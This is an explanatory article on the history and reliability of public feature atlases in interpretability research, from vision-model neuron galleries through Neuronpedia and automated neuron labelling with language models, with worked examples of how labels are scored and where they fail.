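# Open feature atlases and crowd annotation in AI interpretability research

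## What a feature atlas contains and what a label claims

A feature atlas is a public database of the internal parts of a neural network. Each part has its own page, which anyone can search for and link to. The page shows examples of the inputs that activate the part most strongly, some statistics, and a label, which is a short description of what the part seems to respond to. Neuronpedia, an open-source website for interpretability (the study of how AI models work inside), hosts atlases of many language models. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's *Introduction* listed 8.6 million pages for neurons alone, across 10 models. That is too many for people to label by hand, so language models write many of the labels.

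### From neurons to latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer updates the list, and the model uses the final version to predict the next token. The numbers at any point in the model are its activations there. A neuron is one unit of the model's architecture, and its activation on a given token is a single number. The obvious way to study a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common.

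A single neuron in a language model often responds to unrelated kinds of text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, the subject of *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Strictly, a feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French. Under superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with two neurons and three features, whose directions are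 120 degrees apart in the plane. When one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, and a reading along either of the others gives −½. Setting negative readings to zero recovers all three values exactly. But if all three features are present equally, their directions cancel, and the activations are the same as when none is present. Superposition therefore depends on features being rare enough that they seldom occur together. It also means that neither neuron in the example can be dedicated to a single feature.

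Crowding isn't the only cause of mixed neurons. Shi and colleagues note that two features on perpendicular directions will each activate both neurons if those directions are at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which training favours a mixed neuron. Suppose four equally common features occur one at a time, each feature is followed by a different token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

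Since 2024 most atlases have therefore catalogued something other than neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. It encodes an activation vector *x* into a longer list *f*, then decodes that list into an approximation *x̂* of the original:

*f* = ReLU(*E x* + *b*),  *x̂* = *D f* + *c*

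ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training finds the matrices *E* and *D* and the offsets *b* and *c*. Each entry of *f* is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of *D* is that latent's direction. Training pushes *x̂* towards *x* while allowing only a few entries of *f* to be nonzero for any one token, because otherwise the longer list would be no easier to read than the original.

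In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model whose parameters anyone can download. The SAEs come in two sizes, and the smaller turns 4,096 numbers into 32,768 latents. During training, each SAE kept only the 50 strongest latents for each token. The team then replaced that rule with a threshold that lets through about 50 on average.

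This procedure doesn't guarantee that a latent corresponds to anything the model works with. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) defines a feature as a concept that the model operates on, and a latent as a learned direction that may encode one. Atlases, however, mostly use "feature" for the latent itself. Researchers also still study individual neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a neuron involved in naming the capital of a US state. Changing that neuron's activation could flip the model's top answer from the capital to the state (from "Austin" to "Texas", say) in a majority of the examples tested.

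### Latent 15291

Neuronpedia's page for latent 15291 in the Llama Scope SAE for layer 17 is an example of an atlas entry. Its label is "concepts related to the interpretation and understanding of machine learning models".

The first item is the identifier, which combines the model, the SAE and the latent's index, according to *SAE Features*, Neuronpedia's guide to such pages. All three are needed because latent 15291 of another SAE is an unrelated direction. Layer 17 here means the residual stream after the eighteenth of the model's 32 blocks, since the count starts at zero. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that every layer adds to.

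Small print under the label records its origin. The explainer, the model that wrote the label, was gpt-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. The method name, "oai_token-act-pair", refers to explainer prompts that OpenAI published in 2023. Johnny Lin of Neuronpedia later modified them, according to Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*. A bot requested the label. Visitors can vote on labels, add their own and leave comments, but nobody had commented on this latent or put it in a list, and the page shows no sign that a person checked the label.

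To build the page, Neuronpedia ran 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 3,145,728 tokens in total, through the model. The prompts came from SlimPajama, the collection of web pages, code, books and papers on which He and colleagues trained the SAE. The page lists the latent's density, the share of tokens on which it is active at all, as 0.012%. If that figure comes from the same sample, the latent was active on about 377 tokens.

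That is rare even for a latent. About 50 of this SAE's 32,768 latents are active on each token, so the average latent fires on roughly 0.15% of tokens, or some 4,800 times in a sample of this size. The prompts are also only 128 tokens long, while He and colleagues trained on passages of up to 1,024. A latent that responds to something built up over several pages of text would therefore have little chance to fire.

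The page displays the strongest of those few hundred firings, and an explainer typically receives even fewer. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) followed existing methods and used the top five activating sentences when they gave an explainer raw examples. Five of 377 firings is a little over 1%.

The page also lists the output tokens that the feature promotes and those it suppresses. The promoted list begins with "Explanation", "explanations", "explain" and "understandable", and includes "output" and "ranked" further down. The suppressed list includes "lage", "Buen", "isky" and "BigInteger", and has no visible theme. The scores are small, at most 0.22 for promoted tokens and −0.17 for suppressed ones.

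The promoted tokens fit explanation in general at least as well as they fit the explanation of machine learning models, which raises a doubt about the label. A latent for explanations of every kind could easily have received the same label if its strongest activations happened to fall in computer science papers. Visitors can test this on Neuronpedia by typing in new text and seeing the latent's activation on it. A sentence in which a teacher explains photosynthesis would be a sensible first test.

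### Three things the label could mean

The phrase about machine learning models could describe the inputs that activate the latent, describe the latent's effect on the model's output, or name a concept the model uses to produce that output. Anyone who wants to rely on the phrase has to decide which of these it means, because a label can be right about one and wrong about the others.

On the modest reading, a label describes what activates a latent. The top activating examples support this only in part, because they show the latent's strongest activations on one sample of text and not its weaker ones. He et al. had GPT-4o describe latents from the 20 strongest contexts and found by hand that about 10% of the latents they examined were not interpretable. They cautioned that an analysis of top activations may miss how a latent behaves on weaker cases. Top examples also cannot show where a latent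 fails to activate. If latent 15291 did not activate on half of all passages about understanding machine learning models, its five top examples would look the same.

What a feature appears to represent can also depend on the text used to study it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) gave the classic warning about this, using an early Google language model. Neuron 221 had seemed related to song titles, but the sentences that activated it most in a different dataset, 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, were unrelated to them. Each dataset suggested a different simple concept. The paper recommended repeating such experiments on several datasets, but the page for latent 15291 is based on only one.

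Different explainers can give the same latent different labels. For one latent of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, Neuronpedia lists a label from gpt-4o-mini about "economic agreements or negotiations" and one from gpt-4o that reads "names of places or locations". The snippet beside both looks like a citation to the journal *Science of the Total Environment*. The difference is subtler for a latent in GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model. On Neuronpedia, one explainer labels it as responding to reasons given for events, and another as responding to the term "explanation". Top examples that contain both the term and such reasons cannot show which label is right.

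**What it causes.** The promoted and suppressed tokens come from a calculation on the model's weights, not from observing the latent's effect. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) applies the model's final normalisation to the latent's column of *D*, then multiplies by the unembedding matrix, which turns the last layer's numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For a latent at layer 17, this skips the fourteen blocks that come afterwards, any of which could change the result. To observe an effect, a researcher has to steer the model by adding the latent's direction to the activations, or removing it, while the model runs.

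Arad and colleagues found that in Google's Gemma 2 models, the latents that track the input are mostly not the ones that drive the output. One early latent fires on the word "primary", which is also its top promoted token. Turned up high, it made the model write "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". None of the tokens that activated a late latent for "hair" were among its top promoted tokens, but at the right strength it put hair into a fluent sentence. Latents in the middle layers scored low on both tracking the input and driving the output. Latent 15291 sits just past the middle of Llama, so if Llama resembles Gemma in this respect, the latent's promoted tokens may be a poor guide to both what activates it and what it does.

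Sometimes the text that activates a latent and the tokens it promotes together indicate a meaning that neither shows alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a latent that activates on competitive business and financial text and promotes the concept of war, which together suggest trade wars and bidding wars. For 100 latents of Gemma 2, the team compared descriptions written from activating examples with descriptions written from promoted tokens. The two were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, in another 23% the promoted tokens pointed to a broader concept, and in 13% there was no clear relation. The comparison included only descriptions that had passed the team's tests on both the input and output sides, so it probably makes the average label look better than it is. Some latents can barely be described by their inputs at all. *Automatically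 Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports one that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description of what activates it.

A label can fit a latent's top examples and still be wrong about what the latent causes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tested a latent in Alibaba's small Qwen3 model that was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because its top examples were passages where a model remarks that it is only an AI. When asked about its identity, the unsteered model produced such disclaimers 87.5% of the time. If the label described the latent's effect, strengthening the latent should have produced more disclaimers, but at the highest setting there were none. At half that strength, the model took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those samples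 were fully coherent. A Gemma model showed a similar but cleaner switch, from the disclaimer to a collective "we".

Everyday talk about atlases suggests that a label names a concept the model uses. Neuronpedia's own guide, for example, describes a feature as a "thing that the model knows". Of the claims a label can make, this is the hardest to support. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The lowest requires only that information is present in the activations, and the highest requires an account that predicts what the model will do in situations the account was not fitted to. Steering that changes behaviour through the claimed pathway reaches only the fifth level. They also note that a good verbal description does not prove that the network uses the thing described.

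Even labels for very simple concepts can be slightly wrong. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) looked in several SAEs for latents that stand for a word's first letter. No latent matched a letter exactly, and the best-scoring latent for each letter came close in only 5% of cases. The SAEs had learned something closer to "this letter, somewhere near the start", but the difference didn't show up in ordinary label scores. Since even "starts with S" is only roughly right, a label like "the interpretation and understanding of machine learning models" deserves a good deal of caution. Bricken and colleagues declined to decide whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

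An imperfect label can still lead a researcher to the right page, which contains what they need to test the label. How useful an atlas is depends on three questions, which apply to every atlas from the image galleries of the 2010s to the databases of 2026. Which hypotheses about neural networks did it make easy to test, and which are still as hard to test as before? Are its labels right, and does it record enough about their origin for someone else to reproduce them? Did it give people outside the AI companies a real way to check the most capable models, given that an atlas requires access to activations and the leading models of December 2026 have closed weights?

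## Image atlases of vision networks, 2015 to 2022

Researchers first browsed the insides of neural networks with image classifiers. Most were convolutional networks, in which a neuron applies the same small filter at every position in an image. This produces a coarse map of activations, which lets a researcher see which part of a photograph made the neuron fire.

An early gallery came from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues at MIT. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) compared a network that sorts photographs into 205 kinds of place with one that names objects. For each neuron, the team took the 60 images that activated it most and isolated the parts responsible. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to name the common theme and mark any images that didn't fit. Around 60% of the neurons in each layer received a label that fitted more than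 75% of their images. The later layers of the place network contained many apparent object detectors, although its training labels named only places. The team put further pictures of both networks online.

### Matching neurons to a dictionary

Paying people to look at every neuron is a slow way to compare many networks. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) instead used a fixed dictionary of concepts. Its dataset, Broden, merges several image collections in which people had already marked the pixels that show, for example, a cat or a leg. It covers more than a thousand concepts, from colours to whole scenes.

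The method treats each neuron as if its task were to outline a concept. It first finds the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the whole collection. In each image *x*, the pixels above that level form the neuron's region, *M*(*x*). The method compares this with *L*(*x*), the region marked for a given concept, and computes their "intersection over union":

IoU = Σ |*M*(*x*) ∩ *L*(*x*)| / Σ |*M*(*x*) ∪ *L*(*x*)|

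The numerator is the number of pixels in both regions, and the denominator is the number in either, both summed over the images with labels of the relevant kind. A perfect match scores 1. Bau and colleagues classed a neuron as a detector if its best score exceeded 0.04, and labelled it with the best-scoring concept.

A cut-off of 0.04 is low. If the two regions are equal in area, a score of 0.04 means that about 8% of each overlaps the other. The team reported that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, which was what they wanted to compare. But an individual label such as "bus detector" may mean only that "bus" was the best match in the dictionary.

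To check the labels, the team asked Mechanical Turk raters whether each one described most of a neuron's top image patches. The test used a version of AlexNet, a 2012 network, and covered only neurons that people had already labeled convincingly. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, because Broden had too few suitable words for the simple patterns that early neurons respond to.

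The most interesting experiment tested whether neurons were worth cataloguing at all. The neurons of a layer are one set of axes for describing its activations. A random rotation gives different axes that carry the same information, and a network that first undoes the rotation will classify images just as well. If meaningful concepts lay in every direction, the rotated axes should match about as many concepts as the neurons did. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they matched 80% fewer. Without an automatic way to label directions, researchers would have had to pay people to inspect each rotated version.

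The drawback was that nobody could discover a concept missing from the dictionary. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) adds that only about a quarter of the dictionary's concepts match any neuron, and that a match doesn't establish that the network uses the neuron for that concept.

### Drawing what a neuron responds to

Real photographs can leave it unclear what a neuron responds to. If its top images all show dogs on grass, it may respond to the dogs, the grass or the combination. One way around this problem is to make an image from scratch, an idea that goes back to 2009. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert turned this idea into a practical method in *Feature Visualization* (2017), published in the online journal Distill.

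The procedure starts from random noise. Since a network's activations depend smoothly on its input, a computer can calculate, for every pixel, which small change would raise the activation of a chosen neuron. It changes all the pixels a little in those directions and repeats. If *a*(*x*) is the neuron's activation on image *x*, each step is

*x* ← *x* + *η* ∇*a*(*x*)

where ∇*a*(*x*) is the list of those directions and *η* sets the size of the step.

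Without restrictions, optimizing an image to excite a neuron fails because it produces fine, noisy patterns that excite the neuron strongly but don't occur in real photographs. Researchers therefore restrict the image. They can penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step so that only patterns that still excite the neuron after these changes remain. A stronger restriction is to use a second model that has learned what photographs look like. This gives the most realistic images, but it is then unclear which parts reflect the neuron and which reflect the second model. Every optimized image depends to some extent on the restrictions researchers choose.

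A single optimized image can also mislead. For one neuron in GoogLeNet, a 2014 network also known as InceptionV1, the first image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. The team then optimized several images together and rewarded differences between them. Some of these had no eyes, so it seemed more likely that the neuron detected fur texture. The photographs that activated the neuron most were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon that resembled dog fur in texture and colour. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars, so researchers would now call it polysemantic.

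Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested whether such pictures are meaningful to people who haven't spent years looking at them. They generated 100 images for each of more than 3,000 AlexNet neurons and asked paid volunteers whether each set had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of viewers said yes for only 4.3% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer and 3.1% of those in the next layer, compared with 59.3% of the output neurons, which stand for named classes. The instructions told viewers to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a neuron that responds to fur might well have counted as a failure. The low figures are strong evidence against widespread object detectors, but weaker evidence against interpretable neurons in general.

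An appendix to *Feature Visualization* let readers click through the neurons of nine GoogLeNet layers, and was in effect a small atlas. In 2018, Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* announced Lucid, the free software library behind such images, with notebooks that anyone could run in a browser.

### A map of a million activations

Neurons rarely act alone, so a gallery of individual neurons leaves out how they combine. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues compare individual neurons to letters, which reveal less about a language than words do. Their article, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), maps common combinations of neurons.

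The team ran a million photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded one layer's activations at one random position in each, producing a million lists of several hundred numbers. They arranged the lists on a plane using UMAP, an algorithm that places similar lists near one another. They then drew a grid over the plane, averaged the lists in each cell, and optimized an image to match each average. They also labelled each cell with the class its activations most supported. They estimated the support for a class by multiplying each activation by the rate at which increasing it would raise the class's score, then adding up the results.

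On the map of a middle layer, animal heads give way to fur, then to legs standing on ground, then to beaches and open water. While using the map to compare the evidence for "grey whale" and "great white shark", the team noticed a cell that seemed to mix the red stitching of a baseball with a shark's teeth and pink mouth. To test whether a baseball could cause the network to confuse the two, they pasted a small one onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer became "great white shark". They then tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each. The patches produced the intended wrong answer about 40% of the time, and about half the time when the team could choose the best size and corner. The article acknowledges that computer-optimized patches work far more reliably, but people had predicted these errors by looking at a picture of the network's internals.

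The map was poorly suited to building up shared knowledge because its cells have no lasting identity that later researchers could refer to. Its layout depends on the sample of photographs, the UMAP settings and the size of the grid, and the maps of two networks, or even of two layers, don't line up. Researchers can refer reliably to a neuron, though, because its layer and index stay the same for as long as the model's weights do.

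### Microscope and the case for links

In April 2020 OpenAI launched Microscope, a website with a page for every neuron in the significant layers of several widely studied vision models. According to Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope*, a page could show an optimized image, the pieces of training images that activated the neuron most, and sometimes a tuning curve, which plots the neuron's response to artificial test patterns. OpenAI's announcement gives the number of models as eight in its opening and nine further down. Synced reported eight, while VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* reported nine models and millions of images.

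OpenAI gave three reasons for building Microscope. First, it cut the time needed to explore a neuron from minutes to seconds. Researchers could already make the images with Lucid, but the work was tedious. Second, a link for every neuron would let readers check published claims immediately and see which model each claim was about, since five versions of InceptionV1 were in use. Third, visualizing a whole network could take hundreds of hours on a GPU, the kind of processor that runs neural networks, and sharing the results would save others from repeating the work.

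The announcement illustrates the value of links with a claim that a researcher might make, that neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 is a car detector built from a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237). A reader can open the three neurons' pages and check whether the images show cars, wheels and windows. The images are not enough to establish that the car detector is built from the other two, because that depends on the weights connecting the neurons.

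The Circuits collaboration, an open project, aimed to trace such connections. It published short articles in Distill on individual neurons and the weights between them. One of these, *Curve Detectors*, addressed the dispute over whether networks contain meaningful features.

The same project provides the best evidence for the value of speed. OpenAI said quick browsing was essential to discovering high-low frequency detectors, neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a boundary and smooth or blurred texture on the other. Nobody had expected them, and a dictionary like Broden would have been little help in finding them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes fifteen in one early layer of InceptionV1.

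Their article also shows how much work it takes to confirm a pattern after spotting it. The team checked the optimized images against real photographs. They also made artificial patterns, varied the angle and the contrast between fine and coarse detail, and found that each neuron preferred a limited range of angles. In the weights, they found two groups of neurons in the layer below, one for fine detail and one for coarse, which fed opposite sides of each detector. Similar neurons turned up in AlexNet and two other networks, all about a third of the way through. In InceptionV1, they seem mainly to help later neurons find the edges of objects.

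Similar detectors have since been found in mice. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) report many brain cells that respond to a fine texture in one part of their visual field and a fixed, coarser pattern in another. They suggest that these cells help to detect object boundaries. The resemblance makes it less likely that the detectors are a quirk of artificial networks. Analytics India Magazine reported that Microscope's makers hoped neuroscientists would find the site useful, but the mouse result is not evidence that they did.

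### Who followed the links

The argument for scrutiny depends on readers opening the pages and reporting what they find, but few such cases are documented. The clearest uses of Microscope came from OpenAI. Schubert, one of the site's main contributors, also worked on the high-low frequency study. In 2021 OpenAI's researchers used Microscope to examine CLIP, a model that connects images with text, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. Synced mentions that OpenAI invited users to share discoveries in a Distill chat group, but a chat leaves little public record. It is hard to find a published case in which an outside reader used a Microscope page to correct a claim.

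Gale and colleagues ran the networks themselves instead of relying on an atlas. One AlexNet neuron easily met the 75% standard of Zhou and colleagues as a detector of monarch butterflies, since 59 of the 60 images that activated it most were monarchs. But those 59 images were only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the test set, and 72 monarchs didn't activate the neuron at all. At the threshold that best balanced hits against false alarms, more than 99% of the images that exceeded it weren't monarchs.

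That last figure is less bad than it sounds, because monarchs made up fewer than 1 in 500 of the images. Even a neuron that fired on 90% of monarchs and only 8% of other images would be wrong about 98% of the time when it fired. The missed butterflies are a stronger objection to the label. An atlas page built from top activating examples would not have revealed the problem, because it would have shown almost nothing but butterflies.

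The team also examined the three neurons that Network Dissection had scored highest for "bus" in three networks, and none reached the 75% standard. This corrected published claims, and it required public weights and an exact identifier for each neuron. A linkable page supplies the identifier and saves time, but researchers still need to run the model on the images that the page leaves out.

### Sixty thousand paid descriptions

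Microscope's pages showed pictures without written descriptions, so readers had to describe the features themselves. For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), Hernandez and colleagues paid people to describe some 20,000 neurons in seven models, including image classifiers, image generators and a network trained without class labels. Zhou and colleagues had already paid people to name neurons in 2014.

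Three Mechanical Turk workers described each neuron, producing about 60,000 descriptions. Each worker saw the 15 images that activated the neuron most, with the relevant regions highlighted, and summarised them in one sentence. Workers spent about 30 seconds on each description and earned 8 cents for it. They first had to pass a short test by picking the best descriptions for two neurons.

Annotators describing the same neuron often disagreed. Hernandez and colleagues measured agreement with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of two texts and gives identical texts a score of 1. Average agreement ranged from 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the model. Some of the disagreement was over how general to be. Three annotators described one AlexNet neuron as "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus".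 All three descriptions could fit the same 15 pictures, but only the second suggests that the neuron would also respond to a photograph of a picket fence.

The team used the descriptions to train an automatic explainer called MILAN. Given a neuron's top image regions *E*, it looks for the description *d* with the highest value of

log *p*(*d* | *E*) − *λ* log *p*(*d*)

The first term is high if people would be likely to describe those regions that way. The second term lowers the score of phrases that people use for many different neurons, and *λ*, set at 0.2, controls how strongly. Without the second term, vague labels would have an advantage.

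On networks left out of its training, MILAN's labels scored between 0.31 and 0.38 against the human descriptions, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection's. MILAN also scored higher than people did against one another, but this doesn't show that its labels were better, because short, common phrases may be easier to match. Its labels averaged 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for people's, and used a vocabulary less than a quarter the size. Some labels were clearly wrong, such as "noodle dishes" for a neuron whose varied images included brass instruments, and "similar color patterns" for a neuron for sea life.

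Written labels made neurons searchable, and the paper's best evidence comes from such a search. The team looked for neurons with labels about faces in 12 networks trained on photographs with blurred faces. After checking the results by hand, they found 142, compared with 213 in the same kinds of network trained on ordinary photographs. A few of the 142 seemed to respond more strongly to female or Asian faces.

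Another experiment tested what the labelled neurons did. The team trained a classifier on images, half of which had the correct class name written in a corner, then tested it on images with random class names, where its accuracy was 58.8%. MILAN labelled 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined as related to text. Removing just 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, or by 3.1 if the team didn't use the misleading images to decide when to stop removing neurons. Removing neurons chosen without the labels raised it by less than one point. This is better evidence for the labels than their similarity to human wording, because wrong labels would have been little help in choosing which neurons to remove.

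*DeViL* (2023) trained another model on the human descriptions used for MILAN, and it scored 0.382 to MILAN's 0.362 on the same measure. This approach still depended on people, and *CoSy* (2024) notes that MILAN's need for a labelled dataset limits what it can do on tasks beyond that dataset.

### From pictures to text

In 2022 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda brought pages of top examples to language models with a website called Neuroscope. For each neuron, it showed the 20 passages, of 1,024 tokens each, that activated the neuron most. Neuroscope used real text because optimized inputs mostly don't work for text, where a word can't change by a tiny amount the way a pixel can. The site eventually covered 25 models.

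Some neurons responded to patterns so odd that people would be unlikely to include them in a dictionary of concepts. For example, neuron 456 in a one-layer model fires on the word "the" after "love", in what appear to be comments on arts and crafts blogs.

Nanda hoped that beginners would explore the site, but warned that they could easily misread it, for example by deciding that a neuron responds to cutlery when it responds only to forks. He advised them to treat the page as a source of guesses and try to disprove those guesses with new sentences, including some that shouldn't activate the neuron.

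## Labels for every GPT-2 neuron, and a game to improve them, 2023

Visitors to Neuroscope had to work out what a neuron responded to by studying its top examples. In May 2023 a team at OpenAI used GPT-4, then the company's most capable model, to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model whose weights are public. The team published the labels with *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023), and scored each one so that readers could see which might be wrong. That summer Johnny Lin, who had recently left his startup, began building a game in which the public could try to write better labels than GPT-4's.

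### Explain, simulate and score

The team ran GPT-2 XL on a large set of 64-token web excerpts and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), who reused the data for *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, report that GPT-4 then received the five excerpts with a neuron's highest activations. GPT-4 saw each token with its activation beside it and wrote a short label for the neuron. Adding excerpts with weaker activations lowered the labels' scores.

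To test the label, the team used GPT-4 again, as a simulator. This time it received the label and some text but no activations, and it predicted a whole number from 0 to 10 for each token. A sample label in InfoQ's *OpenAI is Using GPT-4 to Explain Neurons' Behavior in GPT-2* (2023) has the neuron finding "phrases related to community". With that label, the simulator should give high numbers to words like "neighbours" and zeros to most others. The score is the correlation between the simulated and real activations:

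*r* = Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*sᵢ* − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)² · Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)²]

Here *aᵢ* is the real activation on token *i*, *sᵢ* is the simulated one, and *ā* and *s̄* are their averages. A perfect match scores 1, and predictions with no linear relation to the activations score 0.

One of the neurons the team found fires on "together", but only after "get". Suppose the test text is "We get together and sing together", with one token per word and invented activations:

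| | We | get | together | and | sing | together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated from "the word 'together'" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Simulated from "'together' after 'get'" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the first label, the numerator is 26.7 and the denominator is 42.2, so the score is 0.63. The second label scores 1. The difference between the simulated peak of 10 and the real peak of 4 doesn't affect the score, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

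If the sentence ended in "songs", both labels would score 1. The score can separate them only when the test text includes "together" without "get", so the choice of text matters. The team used ten excerpts for each neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random, according to Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain that random text alone works badly because most neurons rarely fire.

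The team also used a more demanding test, ablation scoring, which replaces a neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL is running and measures how much the model's next-token predictions change. It compares that change with the effect of fixing the neuron at its average value. A label scores 1 if the simulated activations leave the predictions unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than the average. Ablation scoring took a lot of compute, so the team mostly relied on the correlation, which it found was a reasonable substitute. It also checked that people preferred the labels with higher scores, because a label could score well if GPT-4 could decode it, even if it made no sense to a human reader.

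### Most of the labels scored badly

Pichat and colleagues report that the labels' average score was only 0.15, and scores fell in later layers. OpenAI announced that over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, which it took to mean that the label accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, roughly 0.6% of all the neurons.

OpenAI described most of the neurons with high-scoring explanations as "not very interesting". The team's more striking finds included a neuron for phrases expressing confidence, one for "had" in hypothetical statements, and one that fired when a sequence broke its pattern, as in 1, 2, 3, 5. Dan Mossing found several unusual neurons by comparing GPT-4's labels with a simple lookup table of each neuron's average activation on each token. Such a table can describe a neuron that responds to a particular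 word, but it doesn't account for context.

OpenAI also paid contractors to write labels, which were better than GPT-4's but still scored low. This makes a low score hard to interpret. The label may be wrong, the neuron may have no short description, or the simulator may have misapplied a good label. Atkinson and Feucht note that the simulator was still worse than people at predicting activations. In remarks quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors*, Jeff Wu, who helped lead the project, described neurons that respond to "five or six different things" with no visible pattern. He added that GPT-4 sometimes missed a pattern that was there.

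OpenAI acknowledged several limits. A short label can't describe a complicated neuron, and some neurons may represent concepts for which people have no words. The method also relates activations only to the input text, so a neuron that fires on full stops would get the same label whether it counts sentences or prepares the model to write a capital letter. Since the labels describe correlations, even a high-scoring one could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. The procedure took a lot of computing power.

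The team raised scores somewhat by using a more capable explainer, or by asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its label after seeing the neuron's activations on them. The team also had GPT-4 label a random direction in one layer's activations, adjusted the direction to fit the simulated activations better, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons. Some of that gain arises because the procedure selects directions for their scores, but the result was an early sign that neurons might be the wrong things to label.

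Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, they asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, for 20 words or phrases that fitted it, and placed these in sentences. They also searched a large body of text for other passages on which the neuron fired. The neurons fired on 64% of the text that fitted their labels, and the labels covered only half of the text on which the neurons fired. For instance, the neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

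These figures are a little harsh, because the test counted any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI had only claimed to explain the strongest ones. The missing Thursday is harder to excuse. Huang and colleagues show how such a label can still get a perfect score. If a neuron fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001", its top excerpts will all contain "2000", so the mistake can affect the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5%.

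The same team tested whether the neurons had the effects their labels suggested. In one kind of test, the researchers give a supposed year neuron the activation it had for a different year while GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change. The team found no evidence that the neurons it tested worked this way.

Researchers still adopted the simulation score. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates it with a GPT-2 neuron labelled as responding to citations, whose simulated activations closely match its real ones. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes simulation as a popular way to evaluate labels for language models and extends the method to image models.

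OpenAI wanted to eventually interpret its largest models before and after release, but scores fell steeply as the model under study grew. Outsiders could pay to use GPT-4 as an explainer, but they couldn't apply the method to GPT-4 itself because they had no access to its activations.

### The game

In July 2023 OpenAI released a second set of labels, for GPT-2 Small. OpenAI made them slightly differently, so their scores were not directly comparable with those for GPT-2 XL, according to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. Lin built the first version of Neuronpedia around GPT-2 Small, using OpenAI's data and code together with data from Neuroscope. William Saunders, who had devised OpenAI's scoring method, advised him informally.

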